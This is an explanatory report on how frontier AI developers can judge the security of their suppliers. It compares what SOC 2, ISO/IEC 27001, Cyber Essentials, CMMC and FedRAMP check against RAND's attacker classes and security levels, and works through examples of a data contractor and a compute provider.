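# Security baselines and verification for the suppliers of frontier AI developers

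## Suppliers, the assets they hold and the kinds of security check

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. They rent computing power, hire other firms to write and grade training data, build on outside software and pay specialists to test the finished models. A supplier is any outside firm that holds a developer's assets or has access to its systems. A security baseline is a fixed list of the minimum controls that every firm in a group must have. Verification checks whether a particular firm meets the baseline, using methods that range from a questionnaire to a simulated break-in.

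Most of the worry is about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that gave later work much of its vocabulary, explains their value through costs. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). These prices are old now, but the gap between them makes the weights worth stealing. A thief pays only to run the model, whereas a rival who builds an equal one also has to pay for the training and find the data and methods.

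Training methods are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. A model's weights are terabytes of data stored on servers, whereas an engineer can reveal a method in conversation. Thieves may also want training data, users' conversations, and credentials (the passwords, keys and access tokens that open other systems).

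### What developers buy, and what it exposes

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly who holds these assets. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues made the best public attempt at a map in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). They searched news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026 for ties around 36 model providers, used a language model to extract the links, and after filtering kept 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links. They checked 50 links by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail, but could not check the source for four of the other five. The map records whether one organisation supplies, funds or regulates another, but not what a supplier can access, which matters for security. It also misses private deals, which leave no public document to find.

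Compute providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, run the data centres or cloud machines on which models train and then serve users. The weights are stored on the provider's disks and, while the model runs, in the memory of its chips. Encrypting the disks does not protect the copy in memory. Protecting that copy requires confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate the memory from the machine's owner. In 2024, RAND considered this a major improvement but not yet ready for production.

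Data contractors such as Scale AI and Mercor collect, write, label or grade training data, often through freelancers. They rarely need the model's weights, but they do need instructions, which can reveal which skills the developer wants to teach, what counts as a good answer and where the last model went wrong. With effort, a reader could work out a fair part of the training recipe from them. One contractor may also serve several rivals, so a thief inside the firm could find the work of all of them in one place. In the data that Cen and colleagues gathered, Scale AI appears as a supplier of prepared or labelled data to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

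Software suppliers provide code, packages and online services. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the new and fast-changing software that surrounds a working language model. Tools for tracking training experiments hold data and credentials. Gateways route requests to models from many providers, so a corrupted gateway library puts malicious code in the path of every request. A configuration file left open to the web can expose a firm's API keys, which programs use like passwords to access one another.

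Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or check a developer's claims about safety and security. The audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates require deep, secure access to non-public information, so the auditor also has secrets to protect. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, addresses this problem at least in outline in *Foundational Security Practices*, which recommends clearly scoped rules for any third party that handles model assets for testing.

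What each kind of supplier holds follows mostly from the work it does, and particular contracts give more or less than the typical case.

| Supplier | Weights | Training data and methods | Credentials | User data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Holds them, on disk and in memory | Holds the data and code of each training run | Controls the accounts that administer the machines | Holds prompts and answers while it serves the model |
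| Data contractor | Rarely; its workers usually see only the model's answers | Holds prompts, model answers and grading instructions | Has logins to the developer's labelling tools | Sometimes, where workers grade real conversations |
| Software supplier | Can reach them if its code runs on the machines that store them | Often holds experiment records | Often holds API keys and access tokens | Can reach it if requests pass through its service |
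| Outside evaluator | Usually can only query the model; some audits need more | Sees internal documents and unreleased results | Has test accounts, sometimes with safeguards off | Rarely |

Many buyers of AI could not fill in such a table. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, surveyed 18 people in 13 organisations, from fields such as finance, transport and defence, and 78% reported limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. The sample is tiny, and frontier developers presumably know their direct suppliers better. But a developer may never have heard of the firm that hosts its data contractor's files. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for the strictest protection, adopts a supplier review from NIST, the US standards agency, that also considers how well a supplier can assess the second- and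 third-tier suppliers below it. The usual legal tool for reaching those lower tiers is a flow-down clause, which requires a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers.

### Theft from the supplier, and the supplier as a way in

A thief can steal a developer's assets from a supplier without any contact with the developer, for example by copying weights from a compute provider's disks or grading instructions from a data contractor's shared folders. The direct loss is limited to what the supplier held, so a developer can reduce it in advance by handing over less and requiring deletion when the job ends.

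Attackers can also use a supplier to get into the developer's network, even if the supplier holds nothing worth stealing, because its software runs there or its staff have logins. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software many governments and corporations used, and gained access to thousands of networks. Two years later, as Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre recount, attackers uploaded a package named torchtriton, which imitated a component of the PyTorch machine-learning library and stole data from users' systems. The size of this kind of loss depends on what the developer's own systems allow the supplier's code or account to do, and the supplier can't limit it afterwards. This is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends least privilege, under which every user and program gets only the access its task requires.

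What a check should cover depends on the route of attack. For theft from the supplier, a developer needs to know who can read the stored files and whether anyone would notice a large copy leaving. For entry through the supplier, it needs to know who can alter the software before it ships and how the supplier guards the accounts that have access to the developer's systems. A compute provider has to answer both sets of questions, while a ten-person firm with one popular software package mainly has to answer the second. That firm may matter more than a contractor with a thousand freelancers, even though it would come last in a ranking by invoice size. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated software supply chain attacks as feasible even for the weakest attackers.

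*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American security regimes and found that the electricity and payment card industries acquired common minimum rules because one careless firm could damage the whole network. In both cases, industry bodies wrote rules without waiting for government. The same shared risk is the basic argument for a common baseline among AI suppliers, although a developer's supplier list changes every month, unlike the fixed membership of a power grid.

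### The chain of assurance

A developer with hundreds of suppliers cannot inspect them all in person, so it relies on a chain of assurance. The chain begins with a standard, a published document that sets out what a secure firm does. Mitch and colleagues distinguish prescriptive standards, which specify the security measures to take, from outcome-based standards, which specify the result and let the firm choose the measures.

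A control is a single measure that helps meet the standard. For example, a data contractor might adopt a control that requires a second proof of identity, besides the password, for every account. The contractor must then produce evidence, such as its login settings, a list of accounts and a record of who logged in and how. An assessor, in most schemes an outside firm, compares the evidence with the control, often for a sample of accounts, and reports the result.

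In many certification schemes, an accreditation body, often a national organisation, examines the assessing firms and can withdraw their permission to certify. The relying party, here the developer, trusts the result without repeating the check and sends its data or opens its systems on that basis.

Information is lost at every step between the check and the developer. The developer sees only a summary, or a logo on a website, of a check in which the assessor saw the list of accounts. The scope, meaning the systems, sites and people that the check covers, is the easiest detail to miss. For example, a contractor can hold a valid certificate that covers its head office but not its freelancers' laptops. The developer also relies on an assessor whom the supplier commonly chooses and pays, which creates a potential conflict of interest.

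A failed check must also have consequences for the supplier. The regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied used fines, the loss of privileges and public disclosure. The equivalent for a developer is being willing to end the supplier's contract. That threat is credible against a small labelling firm, but much less so against the company that runs the data centre.

Protocols for checking the security of AI companies themselves are still unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed, and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems came seventh by importance. This is some evidence of a gap, but the source is not disinterested. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge the firm's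 market.

### Five kinds of check

| Check | Who checks | What they check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The supplier itself | Whether it meets a standard, by its own account | Typically once a year, or when a customer asks |
| Certificate | An outside body | Whether everything in scope meets a published standard; the answer is pass or fail | On a fixed cycle, with renewal before the certificate expires |
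| Audit report | An outside assessor | How the firm's controls work, in a written opinion that may record failures | Typically once a year |
| Penetration test | Skilled testers, from outside or in-house | Whether they can break into agreed systems | At intervals and after large changes |
| Continuous monitoring | Software, with people who read its alerts | A limited set of signals, such as settings, missing updates and odd logins | Daily or without pause |

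A certificate shows only that the supplier passed, even after months of assessment. An audit report gives the developer more detail, including the exceptions the assessor found, but this helps only if someone there reads it and knows which exceptions matter. Self-assessment costs the least, but it depends as much on the supplier's competence as on its honesty, because an honest firm will still leave out a server it has forgotten.

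A penetration test is the only one of the five checks in which someone tries to break in. A successful break-in is persuasive evidence of a weakness, but a failed attempt shows the developer only that these testers did not get in during the time they had and within the limits they agreed. Continuous monitoring catches a setting that someone changes the week after an audit, but it covers only what a machine can read, so it cannot show whether an employee would give a password to a convincing caller.

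A compromise assessment looks for traces of an intruder who is already inside. The Frontier Model Forum lists it as a separate exercise, and none of the five checks has to establish whether there is one. Remote attestation is narrower still and covers only what software a machine is running. The hardware signs a statement of this, and the developer can verify the signature remotely. The developer then no longer needs an assessor's word for it, but must still trust the maker of the chip.

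Organisations largely choose how often to repeat a check. The NIST control on supplier reviews in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves the interval blank for each organisation to fill in, and allows either the organisation or an independent third party to do the review.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

A control that stops an amateur may not slow an intelligence service, so RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to sort attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class is defined by the attackers' headcount, skill, time, money and existing access. Each also has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system able to withstand attacks of that class. The resources and levels below are RAND's, while the examples are illustrations.

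| Class | Resources for one operation | Everyday example | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A teenager spends a weekend trying leaked passwords on a contractor's login page | SL1 likely stops them |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person with their own tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker emails fake invoices to fifty small firms and robs whichever one opens them | SL2 likely stops most of them |
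| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | A ransomware gang works on one cloud firm all spring; a resentful manager copies a client's files before leaving | SL3 likely stops them |
| OC4, routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state powers such as legal cover and interception | A foreign intelligence service gets its own candidate a job at a data centre while its hackers probe from outside | SL4 likely stops most of them |
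| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A great power spends years tampering with equipment before it reaches the building | A defender could plausibly claim that SL5 stops most of them |

The budget grows a millionfold from the top of the table to the bottom. The classes mark points on a continuous scale, and each includes the abilities of the less capable classes. OC3 is unusual because it combines two attackers with little in common, a gang and a disgruntled employee. RAND put them together because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

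Under that grouping, a data contractor with a large and changing freelance workforce could adopt every SL2 measure and still be vulnerable to theft by one of its own annotators. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The levels are written for developers that guard their own weights, and they cover suppliers only as items on the list. At SL1, the developer checks the reputation of software before using it. SL2 adds reviews of vendor and supplier security. At SL3, the security of the supply chain has to be commensurate with the developer's own, so suppliers to a developer aiming for SL3 or higher have to meet that standard too. SL5 restricts software and hardware to what the developer makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source.

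RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A supplier's claim to have reached SL3 is therefore a self-assessment, unless an outside body has turned the level into a test and applied it. The definitions don't quantify "likely". The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND thought no one could reach SL5.

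A firm need not protect everything to the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend the scale from weights to training methods, give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted. The same reasoning applies to suppliers. A compute provider that stores the weights faces attackers who want to steal them, while a data contractor that never sees the weights needs a level suited to the instructions, datasets and logins it holds.

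## What the main security certificates check

When a developer asks a supplier for proof of its security, the supplier usually sends one of a few existing documents. American software firms most often send a SOC 2 report, European and Asian firms an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and small British firms a Cyber Essentials certificate. Suppliers to the US government may also have a status under CMMC, the defence department's scheme, or an authorisation under FedRAMP, the programme for cloud services. None of these schemes was designed for model weights. They differ most in how much they leave to the supplier. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 let the supplier choose most of its own controls and decide what the check covers. Cyber Essentials, CMMC and FedRAMP start from fixed lists of controls and restrict what a firm can leave out.

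### SOC 2

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants owns SOC 2, and only a licensed accounting firm can issue the report. The auditor uses the institute's *Trust Services Criteria*, which lists 61 criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report includes the 33 security criteria, and the supplier decides whether to add the other categories. A developer that gives a supplier grading instructions should look for the confidentiality category in the supplier's report. One of the two criteria it adds covers the disposal of confidential information, which matters when a labelling job ends.

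Each criterion describes an outcome, such as removing access when someone no longer needs it, and the supplier writes its own controls to achieve it. One firm may promise to close a departing employee's account within a day and another within a week, and both can pass. The criteria don't specify what kind of attacker the controls must withstand, and they don't require a penetration test, although many firms commission one and offer it as evidence.

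In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date, so the firm could have introduced them only a week earlier. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests a sample of records to see whether the controls worked throughout a period, commonly three to twelve months. For example, if 400 people leave during the period, the auditor might pick 25 at random and check that their accounts were closed properly. If all 25 were, the report will show no exception. But there would still be about a one in twenty chance of that result if the firm had mishandled 11% of the leavers, which is more than 40 accounts. Sampling is good at catching frequent failures, but it can easily miss a rare one, such as a single account left open, and that may be enough for a thief to get in.

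A SOC 2 report has no formal expiry date, but customers generally expect a new one every year. Suppliers often cover the months in between with a "gap letter", an unaudited statement from management that nothing important has changed.

### How to read a SOC 2 report

A labelling firm might send a developer its Type II report for January to June 2026. The auditor's opinion comes near the front. An unqualified opinion means the firm met the criteria, in the auditor's view. A qualified opinion means it met them except in some stated respect, and an adverse opinion means it failed more broadly. An auditor who could not get enough evidence issues a disclaimer of opinion instead. Many buyers stop reading after the opinion, although most of the information they need comes later in the report.

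The firm's own management writes the system description, which states the scope. The developer should compare that scope with what it is buying, including the product name, offices, groups of workers and dates. A report on the firm's "annotation platform" may not cover the shared drive where a project manager keeps the developer's grading guide.

The description also names the subcontractors the service depends on, which auditors call subservice organisations. Under the "carve-out" method, the auditor does not test their controls, and the report only lists the controls that the labelling firm assumes they operate. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor tests their controls too, which requires their cooperation. Firms that rent from a large cloud company nearly always use the carve-out method. The developer then also needs the cloud company's own report, and should check whether the labelling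 firm has read it.

Exceptions appear in a long table of tests, usually towards the back of the report. An entry might record that 3 of 25 sampled former staff kept their accounts for more than a week after leaving, although the firm's control required removal within a day. The auditor can still give an unqualified opinion if other controls made up for the lapse. The developer should ask whether those three accounts could open its data and whether anyone used them after the person left. Management's reply to an exception is often in a separate section that the auditor did not examine.

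Finally, the report lists the controls left to the customer, called "complementary user entity controls". The labelling firm may assume, for example, that the developer reports any change in its own list of authorised users, turns on single sign-on and limits who can export a dataset. The auditor's conclusion depends on these assumptions. If the developer does not assign one of these controls to someone, neither company is monitoring it.

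### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, the process a firm uses to identify its risks, choose controls, check them and correct failures. The current edition, from 2022, has an annex of 93 reference controls, of which 37 are organisational, 8 concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological. The firm compares its chosen controls with this annex, then records in a Statement of Applicability which of the 93 it uses and why it leaves out the rest.

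The firm also defines the scope and uses its own risk assessment to decide which attackers to plan for. A data contractor can decide that foreign intelligence services are not a realistic threat to it and still hold a valid certificate, if it used a documented method to reach that conclusion. The auditor checks whether the firm follows its method, and has limited room to object that the method produced too little security.

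An accredited certification body first reviews the documents, then audits the system in operation by interviewing staff, inspecting records and observing a sample of controls. The auditors do not try to break in. If a firm has many similar sites, they may visit only some of them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. It is a page or two long, and the important part is the sentence that describes the scope. A developer should also ask for the Statement of Applicability, because the certificate does not show which controls the firm excluded.

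ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, has a similar structure to ISO/IEC 27001 but covers managing the development and use of AI. Most of its 38 reference controls concern matters such as responsibilities, a system's effects on people, the quality of its data and the information users receive. A supplier could satisfy the standard while paying little attention to who can copy the weights. If an AI firm holds both certificates, the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is the one relevant to theft.

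### Cyber Essentials and Cyber Essentials Plus

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme with a much shorter list of controls. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets the rules, and a company called IASME runs the scheme for it. The current version, NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), took effect in April 2026 and has five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection.

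Unlike the SOC 2 criteria, these requirements are specific. The firm must install fixes for high-risk or critical flaws within 14 days of release. It must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity) for every cloud service. Administrators need a separate account that they do not use for email or browsing. The rules recommend backups but do not require them. None of the five controls requires the firm to keep logs or watch for large transfers of data.

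The scheme is designed to defend against attacks from the internet that use publicly known tools. In NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, a brochure on the scheme's history, Chris Ensor, a deputy director of the agency, recounts that the designers chose this threat after government investigators examined attacks on several large organisations. The investigators judged the intruders capable but their techniques far from advanced, and concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack. The designers turned down many suggested additions, partly because each would have made the scheme harder and more expensive for the firms using it.

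For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, the firm answers a questionnaire, a board member or director signs it, and an outside certification body marks the answers without testing the firm's machines. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor scans the firm's internet-facing systems and checks a random sample of devices for missing updates, malware protection and other settings. Both certificates last twelve months. NCSC counted 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025, and gave the failure rate as 1.1%. This low rate is hard to interpret because the questions are public and firms can prepare, so many of those that would fail may never apply.

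The marking has since become stricter, according to IASME's *Important Update* (2026). A firm now fails automatically if it does not use multi-factor authentication on a cloud service that offers it, even where the feature costs extra, or if it does not install serious updates within 14 days. IASME also changed the Plus test after finding that a few firms had updated only the devices in the assessor's sample. A firm that fails the update test must now fix the problem and be retested on both the original sample and a new random one. If it fails again, it also loses its basic certificate.

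The firm agrees its scope with the certification body in advance. It can certify either everything or a part of its network that a firewall separates from the rest, but it cannot leave out its cloud services or choose a scope with no end-user devices. The public certificate record now shows a full description of the scope and every legal entity it covers. Firms must describe what they left out, but IASME does not publish that description, so a developer has to ask the supplier for it.

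For a software supplier, the most important gap in the rules is the supplier's own product. The rules cover publicly available commercial web applications but exclude bespoke and custom components, and they refer developers of such code to a separate code of practice. A certificate held by the firm that writes a popular AI library is therefore some evidence about the security of its programmers' laptops, but little evidence about how an outsider might insert code into the next release.

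Some British government contracts require Cyber Essentials. According to the government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, businesses, including leading banks, increasingly use it for their suppliers. St James's Place, a wealth management company, asked the more than 2,800 independent firms in its partner network to get the Cyber Essentials Plus certificate.

### NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC

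SP 800-171 is a NIST standard for private firms that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. It comes closer to a standard against theft than the schemes above, because its purpose is to keep that information confidential. The second revision has 110 requirements in 14 families, from access control to physical protection. A companion document breaks these into 320 points, which an assessor checks by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing systems. NIST published a third revision with 97 requirements in 2024, but the defence department still uses the second.

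The US Department of War, until recently the Department of Defense, uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to verify that its contractors meet these requirements. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements and protects ordinary contract information. The contractor assesses itself every year and must meet all 15. Level 2 applies the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 to "controlled unclassified information", which the government and firms working for it must handle with particular safeguards. A Level 2 result is valid for three years if the firm reaffirms its compliance each year. A firm with limited gaps can get conditional status and then has 180 days to close them.

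Level 3 adds 24 requirements from another NIST standard, SP 800-172. SecurityWeek says Level 3 is meant to counter advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, patient and often state-backed intruders. Government assessors carry out the Level 3 check every three years.

The Department of Defense suspended CMMC's second phase on 13 July 2026 and started a review, citing the burden on smaller businesses. The first phase, which started on 10 November 2025, introduced self-assessments. The second was due a year later and would have required many Level 2 contractors to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that a memo of 3 September ordered contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*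 (2026) reports that the review's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in late October. The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified about the scheme in Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* explains that contractors with the relevant contract clause must still implement SP 800-171, report incidents and pass the duties on to certain subcontractors. The department will rely on self-assessments and selected government-led checks. A supplier that claims "CMMC Level 2" in late 2026 may therefore mean that an outside assessor passed it or that it passed itself, and a developer should ask which.

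Prime contractors, which deal with the department directly, can still require outside assessments of their subcontractors. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer 2026 survey in which only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the second-phase requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5% were still deciding. Redspin, the firm behind the survey, sells CMMC assessments.

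The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that set up the scheme, applies it to every system that processes, stores or transmits the government's information, and to subcontractors at all tiers that handle it. This is stricter than letting the firm choose the scope. But an AI developer's model weights or grading instructions do not become controlled information just because they are valuable. Unless they belong to work for the government, a supplier can keep them on systems that CMMC assessors don't check.

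Some equipment within the boundary also gets a lighter check. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Scope* for Level 2 requires the firm to document "specialised assets" such as industrial control systems and test equipment. The assessor reviews that documentation but does not assess the equipment against the other requirements. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in September that CMMC did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient, according to MeriTalk. A data centre's power and cooling systems raise much the same problem.

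### FedRAMP

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the cloud services that its agencies use. It sorts services into Low, Moderate and High levels according to the harm that a breach would cause, and each level has a list of required controls. The lists therefore depend on the value of the data and don't specify which class of attacker a service must withstand. The controls are drawn from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. In the versions based on its fifth revision, the Low list has 156 controls, Moderate has 323 and High has 410.

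Under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, a provider defines the boundary of the service it wants to sell, and the government checks whether that boundary includes everything that handles federal data. An accredited assessor then examines the controls and runs a penetration test. Under the programme's guidance, the test includes an attempt by one customer to reach another customer's data, which matters to developers who share machines with other customers. Authorised services undergo a new assessment every year and report vulnerability scans every month. In March 2025 the programme announced a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on long written descriptions, so a developer should ask which process a provider went through.

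Federal agencies are the main customers, but the requirement also applies to private firms. Defence contractors that keep certain protected information in a cloud must choose a provider that meets the Moderate baseline or an equivalent. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a November settlement in which the alleged failures included storing engineering documents with a provider without making sure that the provider met this requirement.

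An authorisation covers a particular service, and large providers often run separate regions for government customers. If a developer trains its models in an ordinary commercial region, the provider's approval for its government region is at best indirect evidence of the commercial region's security.

### A data contractor with 2,000 freelancers

A data contractor might have 40 staff in one office and 2,000 freelancers who log in from their own computers to grade a model's answers. It might store the developer's instructions, prompts and model answers on a rented cloud platform. Malicious software on a freelancer's laptop could leak every task that appears on the screen.

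For Cyber Essentials, the 40 staff and their devices are in scope, including any personal phone or laptop they use for work beyond calls, texts and login codes. The freelancers' own devices are out of scope, because NCSC excludes those belonging to a "third party contractor", but every account the firm owns is in scope, even when an outsider uses it. The assessment would therefore cover how the firm opens and closes the freelancers' 2,000 accounts and whether each needs a second proof of identity, but not the state of the laptops used to access them. If everyone has one device, a Plus assessor would draw the sample from 40 machines and leave out 98% of those in use. The firm remains responsible for confirming that the other devices are properly configured, but the assessment doesn't cover how it does so.

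This reading is uncertain because the rules do not define "contractor". They put an employee's own device in scope, and a freelancer who works full-time under the firm's direction looks a lot like an employee. The firm should settle the question with its certification body and show the developer the answer. Any laptop the firm lends to a freelancer is clearly in scope, because the rules cover all end-user devices the firm owns.

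The result of a SOC 2 report depends on how management describes the system. Management could define it as the labelling platform, its cloud hosting and the 40 staff who run it. The auditor would then test access to the platform and could well sample freelancers' accounts, but probably wouldn't test freelancers' devices unless the firm had written a control covering them. A careful firm might write a control that stops freelancers from downloading files, which the auditor would then test.

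ISO/IEC 27001 makes it harder for a contractor to ignore its freelancers, because the standard's annex includes controls on remote working, user devices, background screening and confidentiality agreements. The contractor can still limit the audit by certifying only its head office, or by deciding that access through a browser reduces the risk enough and accepting what remains. A narrow scope also makes the audit cheaper, because auditors base the length of a visit partly on the number of people working within the scope.

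CMMC would matter only if the contractor also labelled data for a defence customer. A freelancer's laptop that stored the controlled information would then be in scope. The contractor could avoid this by giving freelancers a remote desktop that sends them only an image of the screen, because the Level 2 rules exclude devices that only display such an image. In practice, it would probably build a separate, well-protected area for the defence work and leave the AI developer's project outside it. FedRAMP might cover the rented cloud platform, but not how the contractor has set up its accounts there.

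None of these checks would address the risk of a freelancer photographing the screen. The developer can reduce how much information leaks this way by splitting up the work so that no one person sees much of it.

### A compute provider in another firm's building

Many compute providers own their servers but rent the space that houses them. A provider might, for example, keep its machines in a locked cage while the landlord manages the doors, guards, cameras, power and cooling, and sometimes sends technicians to replace a part. Someone with a key could remove a disk or attach a device to a server without going through the network.

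A SOC 2 auditor would treat the landlord as a subservice organisation. Under the carve-out method, the auditor tests the provider's logins, updates and monitoring but not the landlord's doors. On physical entry, the report states only that the provider assumes the landlord controls it. The developer therefore also needs the landlord's report, covering the building the provider uses and an overlapping period. That report may also carve out the company that supplies the guards.

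The provider can satisfy many of the 14 physical controls in ISO/IEC 27001 through its contract with the landlord. The auditor may accept the landlord's certificate as evidence instead of inspecting the entrance. If the provider has many sites, the auditor may not visit this one that year. The developer should check that the scope of both the provider's and the landlord's certificates includes the street address.

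Cyber Essentials would cover the provider's firewalls, server settings, and administrators' accounts and laptops. It has no controls on entry to the building and does not require the provider to encrypt its disks. Its rules also exclude attacks that someone can launch only from within range of a wireless device, so it largely does not address an attacker in the car park.

SP 800-171 includes physical requirements for the building, such as limiting who can enter, escorting visitors and keeping records of access. The provider has to show whether it or the landlord meets each one. But under CMMC these requirements apply only where government information is present, and the building's cooling controls would probably count as specialised assets, if they are in scope at all. A provider whose cloud holds a defence contractor's controlled information would in any case need to meet FedRAMP Moderate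 or its equivalent.

FedRAMP covers this site most fully, because its lists include a family of physical and environmental controls and the provider must account for those it leaves to the landlord. The assessor would normally inspect the data centre. This helps the developer only if its own machines are inside the authorised boundary, since the next rack in the same cage could belong to a commercial service that no FedRAMP assessor has examined.

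### The schemes side by side

The table shows each scheme as it stood in November 2026, with FedRAMP at its Moderate level.

| Scheme | Controls | Who sets the scope | Who assesses, and how | How long the result lasts | Attacker assumed | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | 33 security criteria, up to 61 in all; the supplier writes the controls | The supplier | An accounting firm reviews the design on one date | No formal expiry | None named | Business customers, mainly American |
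| SOC 2 Type II | As for Type I | The supplier | An accounting firm tests samples from a period, commonly 3 to 12 months | No formal expiry; customers expect a new report each year | None named | Business customers, mainly American |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management rules and 93 reference controls, with reasons for any left out | The supplier | An accredited body examines documents, staff and samples | 3 years, with yearly audits | Whichever the supplier's risk assessment includes | Business customers in many countries |
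| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management rules and 38 reference controls on AI | The supplier | A certification body, in a similar way | 3 years, with yearly audits | None; theft is not its subject | Some buyers of AI services |
| Cyber Essentials | 5 technical controls | The supplier, in agreement with the certification body; cloud services must be in | An outside body marks a signed questionnaire | 12 months | Someone on the internet with publicly known tools | Certain UK government contracts; some banks |
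| Cyber Essentials Plus | The same 5 | As for the basic certificate | An assessor tests a random sample of devices | 12 months | As for the basic certificate | Some large firms, for their partners |
| CMMC Level 1 | 15 requirements | Follows the government's contract information | The contractor itself | 1 year | None named | US defence contracts |
| CMMC Level 2 | 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | Follows controlled unclassified information | The contractor itself; the department has suspended its demand for outside assessors | 3 years, with yearly affirmation | None named | US defence contracts; some prime contractors want an outside assessment |
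| CMMC Level 3 | The same 110 and 24 more | Follows certain controlled information | Government assessors; no new requirements during the suspension | 3 years | Advanced persistent threats | A small part of US defence work, once the suspension ends |
| FedRAMP Moderate | 323 controls | The provider proposes it and the government reviews it | An accredited assessor, with a penetration test | Continuing, with yearly assessments and monthly scans | None named; the controls follow the harm from a breach | US agencies; defence contractors that use a cloud |

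## Threat models: which thefts a checklist can stop

Most security certificates don't specify an attacker, so a developer judging a certificate also needs a threat model, a description of who might steal an asset and how. RAND's 2024 report on model weights introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale and also lists the routes by which weights might be stolen.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, 6 government specialists in national security and 6 prominent figures from the security industry. With their help, RAND defined classes of attacker and then listed routes for stealing weights. The researchers included a route if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

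The list has 38 routes in nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other unusual access to networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

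The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score covers a 20-point range in the percentage chance that a single operation succeeds, from up to 20% for a score of 1 to more than 80% for a score of 5. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily completing the theft. The hypothetical victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, which includes multi-factor authentication and fairly regular updates. The scores therefore estimate the risk that remains after a minimal baseline is in place.

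RAND assigned each countermeasure to a security level by finding the weakest class of attacker with a score above 1 for the relevant attack. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and professional opportunists but 4 for the class that combines crime syndicates and insiders, so programmes against insider threats first appear at SL3. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

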